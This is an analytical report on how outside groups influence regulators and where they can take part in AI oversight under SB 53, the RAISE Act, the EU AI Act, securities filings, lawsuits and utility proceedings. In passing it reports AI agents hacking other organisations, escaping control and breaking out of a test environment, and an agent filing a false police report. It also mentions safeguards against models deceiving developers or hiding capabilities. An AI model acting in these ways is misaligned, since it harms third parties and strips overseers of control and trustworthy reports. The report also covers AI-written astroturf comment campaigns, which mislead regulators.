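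Judge-Lord's method could still miss some influence. An agency that expects a campaign may soften its draft before anyone comments, and the scoring gave more weight to changes in wording than to delays. Some campaigns also appear to have succeeded. In 2014 the FCC proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, then changed course after many people objected. Balla and colleagues cite an analysis that concluded the agency had "capitulated". The issue was easy to understand and politicians cared about it, so the FCC may have learned something useful from the comments about the political risk.

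A campaign might also work indirectly, by getting legislators to pressure the agency. Judge-Lord reports in the abstract that coalitions with more members of Congress did better. But in the chapter's main regression, each extra member was associated with an increase of less than 0.01 points, far too small to distinguish from zero.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

The best-documented comment fraud also targeted the FCC. In 2017 the agency considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York attorney general's office found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake.

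Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters, but most used people's names without consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. The FCC repealed the rules, but its chairman had already wanted to, so the repeal is little evidence of whether the fake comments worked.

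Software can now also make each message different. When Southern California's air quality board considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation in Government Technology. The board, which usually gets a handful of comments on an item, rejected the plan 7 to 5.

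The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unaware senders could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, and the consultant behind it said it had helped real residents contact the board.

Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Their account is stronger evidence than timing alone, and two changed votes would have passed the plan. But almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the comments, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate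 AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area over rules to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. The timing alone is weak evidence that the group influenced the recommendation.

Varied wording will also make campaigns harder to study. Judge-Lord identified form letters by looking for a ten-word phrase shared with at least 99 other comments. A language model can word the same argument differently for each of 20,000 people, and this method would count each letter as independent. Officials who rely on duplicate text to recognise a campaign have the same problem. A genuine group with many members may suffer most, because officials who cannot tell real letters from fake ones may discount all of them.

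### Briefs to the Supreme Court, and to a trial judge

Amicus briefs are easier to study than comments because the Supreme Court publishes its votes and each brief names the side it supports. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) examined more than 6,000 cases argued over 50 years. A side with one or two more supporting briefs than its opponent tended to win somewhat more often, but a larger advantage brought little or no further gain. Kearney and Merrill thought this fitted the idea that briefs help by giving the justices new information, since when a side has many briefs, the later ones usually repeat the earlier ones.

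Collins (2008), in *Friends of the Supreme Court*, found that individual justices were more likely to vote for a conservative or liberal result when more briefs argued for it, even after accounting for their ideology. This makes it less likely that the briefs merely followed votes the justices would have cast anyway.

In *Quality Over Quantity* (2013), Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt asked whether it matters who signs a brief. They mapped which groups had signed briefs together between 1946 and 2001 and treated the best-connected groups as the most powerful. When one side had many more briefs, the power of its supporters made little difference. When the numbers were about equal, the side with better-connected supporters had an advantage. A small group might therefore gain more from one well-connected co-signer than from a second brief.

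All three studies are hard to interpret because strong cases attract support. If experienced groups prefer to join the side they expect to win, their briefs will seem to work even when the justices ignore them.

The results may not apply to a trial judge, such as the one who accepted Encode's brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases because they raise broad legal questions, and it can overrule its own precedents. Arguments about consequences for people outside the case are therefore useful to it. A trial judge must follow higher courts and often has to decide what happened, using evidence the other side can test. An amicus cannot supply that evidence, as the former OpenAI employees found when the same judge refused their brief.

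A trial judge may receive only one or two amicus briefs, while the Supreme Court can get dozens in a major case. If Kearney and Merrill are right that the first brief matters most, a brief that covers something the parties missed could matter more in a trial court than in the Supreme Court. They studied only the Supreme Court, so their data don't show whether this is true.

### Whether large or unusual coalitions help

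Coalitions often advertise the number of signatories on their letters. Judge-Lord, like several earlier studies, found that larger coalitions did somewhat better in rulemaking. In the main model, doubling a coalition's size was associated with a gain of about 0.2 points on the scale from −2 to 2. But much of this came from the difference between organisations that lobbied alone and those with any allies. When Judge-Lord compared the same organisation's results across rules, being in a larger coalition made no clear difference.

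Carpenter and colleagues found that groups with more members were no more successful in changing financial rules. So there is little reason to expect a fiftieth signature to help a coalition much unless the new signatory brings evidence, money or a connection that the others lack.

A coalition's variety may matter more than its size. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of different kinds of organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. If a business association and a consumer group make the same request, an official has less reason to dismiss it as self-interest, and the two groups may also know different things. But Dwidar also found that coalitions with more resources had more influence, according to Carpenter and colleagues.

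A diverse coalition can also be a sign that the request was reasonable, since an extreme demand would not have attracted such different groups. Diverse coalitions can still lose, as the one that backed Avangrid's settlement in New Mexico did.

### From association to cause

Most of these studies show correlations. Researchers can control for the causes they have measured, such as an organisation's wealth or the president's party, but the data rarely include an official's private views.

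Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel is Policy*, found that rules overseen by an official who disagreed politically with the president took longer, drew more negative comments and were more likely to end up in court. The disagreement inside the government could explain both the comments and the delay, so someone who looked only at those two might wrongly conclude that the public had slowed the rule down.

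None of the studies described here covers letters to attorneys general, which were the outsiders' main tool in the .org and OpenAI disputes. These letters are harder to study than comments on rules because an attorney general usually publishes no draft agreement to compare with the final one. Public support might matter more to an elected attorney general than to the EPA's staff, but that is a guess that can't be confirmed from studies of rulemaking.

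Some studies come closer to showing cause. Fremeth and colleagues compared each state before and after it created a utility consumer advocate. In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter tracked bank share prices within the day around Federal Reserve announcements about rules. Banks that had commented outperformed those that had not by a total of $7 billion. The short window leaves little time for unrelated news to affect prices, but it does not fully solve the selection problem, since banks with the most to gain from a rule may also be the most likely to comment.

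The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a group chose at random which deals to write about. An experiment on mergers would need a very large sample, because federal agencies act against only about 1% of reported mergers. If a complaint raised that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 mergers with a complaint and 2,300 without one to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Together, that is more than all the mergers reported in the United States in two years.

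A group could get an answer much sooner by randomizing its requests instead. If it wanted a regulator to impose 20 conditions, it could put a random ten in its letter, and researchers could later check whether the regulator adopted more of those than of the ten left out. Each letter would provide 20 observations about the same deal and the same official. Few advocates would agree to leave out half of what they want, but they might agree to ask for everything and randomly choose ten requests to support with a page each of legal argument and proposed wording. That would test whether the extra detail is worth the lawyers' time.

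## Where outsiders can enter AI oversight now

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have never been charities, so no attorney general can require them to protect charitable assets. Outside groups that want to influence these companies have to rely on consumer law, securities law or the new AI statutes, and most of these laws let them do little more than send a letter.

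| Where the decision is made | Can an outside group see the evidence? | Must anyone answer it? | Can it appeal? | Can it recover its costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI safety law (SB 53) | Only what companies publish | No | No | No |
| New York's AI safety law (RAISE Act), from January 2027 | Only what companies publish | Only comments on proposed rules | Only against a rule | No |
| Complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act | No | The authority must take it into account | Not under Article 85 | No |
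| Federal Trade Commission investigation | No | No | No | No |
| Federal testing of new models | No | No | No | No |
| Securities filings before a share sale | Yes, once the filing is public | No | No | No |
| Lawsuit under California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes, if the case survives early motions | Yes | Yes | Usually only if it wins |
| Utility commission case on power for data centres | Usually, under confidentiality rules | Generally, on material issues | Usually | In a few states |

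### California: anyone can report, but only the state can sue

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

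The definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, or if it leads to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not qualify (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

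A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). An outside group that finds a violation can therefore only publicise it and hope that the attorney general acts.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, the small watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, tried this five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

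OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxy tests for that ability, not a definitive one. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone.

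OpenAI might always have intended this reading, but it explained it only in the safety report it released with the model. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so ambiguity may be a weaker defence than OpenAI suggested. Only a court could settle that, and the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

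By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the three major models OpenAI had released since then. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. This accusation is stronger than the February one because SB 53 gives outsiders a written promise that anyone can compare with the safety reports.

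However, the company writes that promise itself. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework weaker than OpenAI's older one, and notes that it mostly covers models released to the public rather than those used inside the company. The penalties are also small. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, or 0.0003% of the $1 trillion that investors might value it at when it goes public.

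*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, warned that without independent checks, the state would enforce SB 53 only in flagrant cases. That may be right, but it is too early to tell. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said the office was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with state law. When Bonta sued OpenAI that November, he relied on older laws with broader remedies.

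### New York and the European Union

Outsiders cannot sue under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

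New York offers outsiders one opening that California does not. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act creates an office in the state's financial regulator and lets it write rules. State agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and publish a response to them. A group with a good lawyer could use this process to influence what developers must disclose, and research on federal rulemaking suggests that a detailed comment would have more influence than a petition with thousands of names.

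Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product rules in each member state. Complainants do not need to have suffered any harm, which makes this right broader than anything in the American laws. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not require it to report back or give the complainant a right to challenge its decision. (EU data protection law gives people both.)

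The right to complain to national authorities also fits the largest developers badly, because the European Commission's AI Office, not those authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For these models, the act gives "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model, a separate right to complain. Advocacy groups can still write to the AI Office, but without that right. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked other organisations, and that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies.

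### Federal investigations and secret tests

Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, notes that in October 2026 the FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. Outside groups have no more access than EPIC had when it complained about WhatsApp. They would get a formal role if the FTC settled, because it normally publishes a proposed settlement and takes comments for 30 days. Even then, only the company could appeal the final order.

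Federal testing of new models is even more closed to outsiders. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month the government also forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, a model it had just launched (Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026)). Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued in October that the result was in effect a licensing system. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

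A group that objects to a licensing decision can usually read the rules and the decision. Under the AI framework, it can only request these records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the government refuses. The government could argue that the records contain trade secrets or classified material, which would be true of some test results. It has a much weaker case for withholding the framework's basic procedures, such as who decides and what happens when a model fails.

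### What companies have to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its risks and its directors' conflicts of interest in a filing with the SEC. Anyone can read the filing once it is public, and the company can be liable to investors if it leaves out something important. So outside groups get some of their best evidence from these filings, even though securities law was not written to oversee AI. For example, EyesOnOpenAI learned from another company's filing that OpenAI's leaders had invested in one of its suppliers.

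The SEC judges whether a company has told investors enough, not whether it is safe or well run. Both the coalition and the ten attorneys general who wrote to the SEC about OpenAI therefore framed their concerns as missing disclosures. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to publicly disclose conflicts, material relationships and executives' transactions, and warned that an omission could lead to an investigation under securities laws, Bloomberg Government reported. The coalition went further and asked the SEC to delay the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had explained the risks of its structure. The timing was bad because the SEC had proposed requiring less disclosure from the most valuable new companies, according to Aguilar and Bracy.

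The SEC does not have to answer either letter. The state officials' letter probably carries more weight, since they can investigate the company themselves.

A public share sale could also give outsiders a way to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and 2% of either would cost billions. After a listing, 20 foundations with $100,000 of shares each could meet the threshold. Winning would still be hard, because directors have wide discretion over how they strike the balance.

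### Four nonprofits ask a judge for a freeze

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. The nonprofits' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Their team also includes Tyler Whitmer, who signed Encode's brief in the Musk case and helped write the Not For Private Gain letter.

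*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their products. One passage comes from a securities filing that Anthropic had amended two days earlier, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

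The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking the Unfair Competition Law, partly by building systems that improve themselves and releasing systems that hack or can escape control. They also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or its use of property. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, uses the same two legal theories.

A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the threat from AI (ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The California Supreme Court supported this kind of argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that an organisation can have standing if it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its mission, as long as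 it was not just preparing to sue. The nonprofits will need to show what work they gave up, and when. But they do not need the attorney general's permission, which they would have needed to enforce a charitable trust.

If the case survives the companies' first motions, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They could also ask for their lawyers' fees if they won. No other route in the table gives an outside group all of these options against the AI developers themselves.

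Winning will be much harder than getting into court. The nonprofits want a single state judge to halt an industry, and California courts sometimes decline to apply this law when a case would draw them into complex economic policy. Much of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. The companies' own warnings help show that the risk is real, but a chief executive's estimate that AI could go badly does not prove that a particular model is unlawful. A narrower order, such as one against testing hacking agents without monitoring, seems easier to win than a halt.

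State officials are asking for similar orders. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states sued in October, seeking penalties and limits on self-improving models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Judges may be more willing to grant those requests because they come from elected officials who can enforce the law. As of mid-November, Florida's motion was pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

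### Power for data centres: a proceeding outsiders can join

AI companies need huge amounts of electricity, and in most states a commission sets the terms on which utilities supply it. Outside groups can intervene in the commission's cases, as TURN does in California.

A 2025 case in Ohio shows how this works. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, had stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because it could not serve all those that had asked. In May 2024 it proposed to the state's utilities commission that large data centres pay, for ten years, for at least 90% of the power they reserved, even if they used less. The worry was that other customers would otherwise have to pay for lines built for a data centre that never opened or used less power than it had requested.

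Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the terms, arguing that they singled out one industry. In October 2024 the parties filed two competing settlements. The technology companies backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the state's consumer office signed the other, along with Ohio Partners for Affordable Energy, a nonprofit that works for low-income households. The commission adopted this second settlement on 9 July 2025. For up to 12 years, data centres larger than 25 megawatts must now pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. For example, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85.

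The nonprofit was on the winning side but probably made little difference to the result, because the utility had proposed similar terms before anyone intervened, and the commission's staff and a state office supported them too. But Google and Meta had to make their arguments on a public record, in a case where a small charity could question their witnesses and appeal if it lost. Neither company has to do that when it releases an AI model.

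Some information is kept from the public even in utility commission cases. In December 2025 an environmental group sued Wisconsin's commission for more openness about a Meta data centre, according to Sustainable Tech Partner. Utility commissions can also decide only who pays for power and whether the supply is reliable. An intervenor could delay a data centre or make it more expensive, but could not ask the commission to consider whether the AI models running there were safe.

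### Giving outsiders more rights, and the objections

A public docket could bring a utility commission's openness to AI oversight. This is an official file that holds a company's submissions, the regulator's questions and outsiders' replies. California could open one for each large developer every year, since SB 53 already requires an annual review of the safety framework. With such a docket, The Midas Project could have asked about the missing risk tiers in a proceeding where OpenAI had to respond.

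An annual docket would not hold up model releases, as a full hearing before each one would. PG&E's rate case took more than two years, while OpenAI released three major models between June and early September 2026. At that pace, hearings would either stop releases or finish after the models no longer mattered. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than approval before release, which leaves companies room to experiment. An annual docket would keep that advantage, but outsiders would usually be correcting the rules for the next model rather than stopping the current one.

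Companies would also object that a docket exposes trade secrets. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued over another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Utility commissions address this concern by showing confidential material only to people who promise to protect it. SB 53 already has part of such a system. Companies may redact sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. The law does not give anyone outside the company a right to challenge a redaction.

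Security is a harder problem. A leaked price list costs a company money, but a leaked account of how an AI agent broke out of its test environment could help someone attack other systems, and no court order can undo that. Outsiders will probably have to rely on government-vetted experts for the most sensitive details, and there are few of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, recommends that the state build its ability to check companies' claims. The guide's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the guide, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports.

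A right to petition would be easier to set up than a docket. Federal law already lets anyone petition an agency to write a rule, and the agency has to give reasons if it refuses. In 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment, a small nonprofit, and its allies petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that its reasons were inadequate. But a petition has to go to an agency with the power to write the rule, and no federal agency has clear authority over the safety of AI models.

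California could create a similar right for enforcement by requiring the attorney general to say within 90 days whether he would pursue an alleged breach of SB 53. Under that rule, The Midas Project would have had an answer about GPT-5.3-Codex by mid-May. Prosecutors have good reason to dislike this because announcing an investigation can warn the target and damage a company that did nothing wrong. Requiring an answer only when the office declines would not help much, since silence after the deadline would reveal an investigation.

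The state could instead let outsiders sue if the attorney general does not. California has done this since 1986 under Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals. A private group can sue after giving 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor has done so, and it keeps a quarter of any penalty. A quarter of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation. Businesses have long complained that Proposition 65 rewards lawyers who file weak cases and settle quickly. That risk would be smaller with a handful of AI developers that can afford to fight than with thousands of shops. But a vague framework would still invite weak claims, and companies might respond by promising less.

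Any of these rights would be more useful to small groups if someone paid for their work. A fee on developers could fund that work, much as payments from utilities fund it in California. A $400,000 intervention would equal 0.08% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. Congress tried something similar in 1975, when it let the FTC pay groups to take part in FTC rulemaking. Businesses complained that the money went to groups that agreed with the agency's staff, and Congress later restricted and then abolished the programme.

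Competitors would use these rights too. Meta urged Bonta to block OpenAI's restructuring, and every developer would have a reason to question a competitor's framework and slow its next release. Excluding competitors altogether would shut out some of the best-informed critics. A better rule might let them submit evidence but deny them payment and access to confidential files. The rule would also have to cover groups that competitors fund, so intervenors would need to disclose their major donors. OpenAI sought that kind of information when it subpoenaed its critics, and some donors might stop giving if a company they had opposed could see their names.
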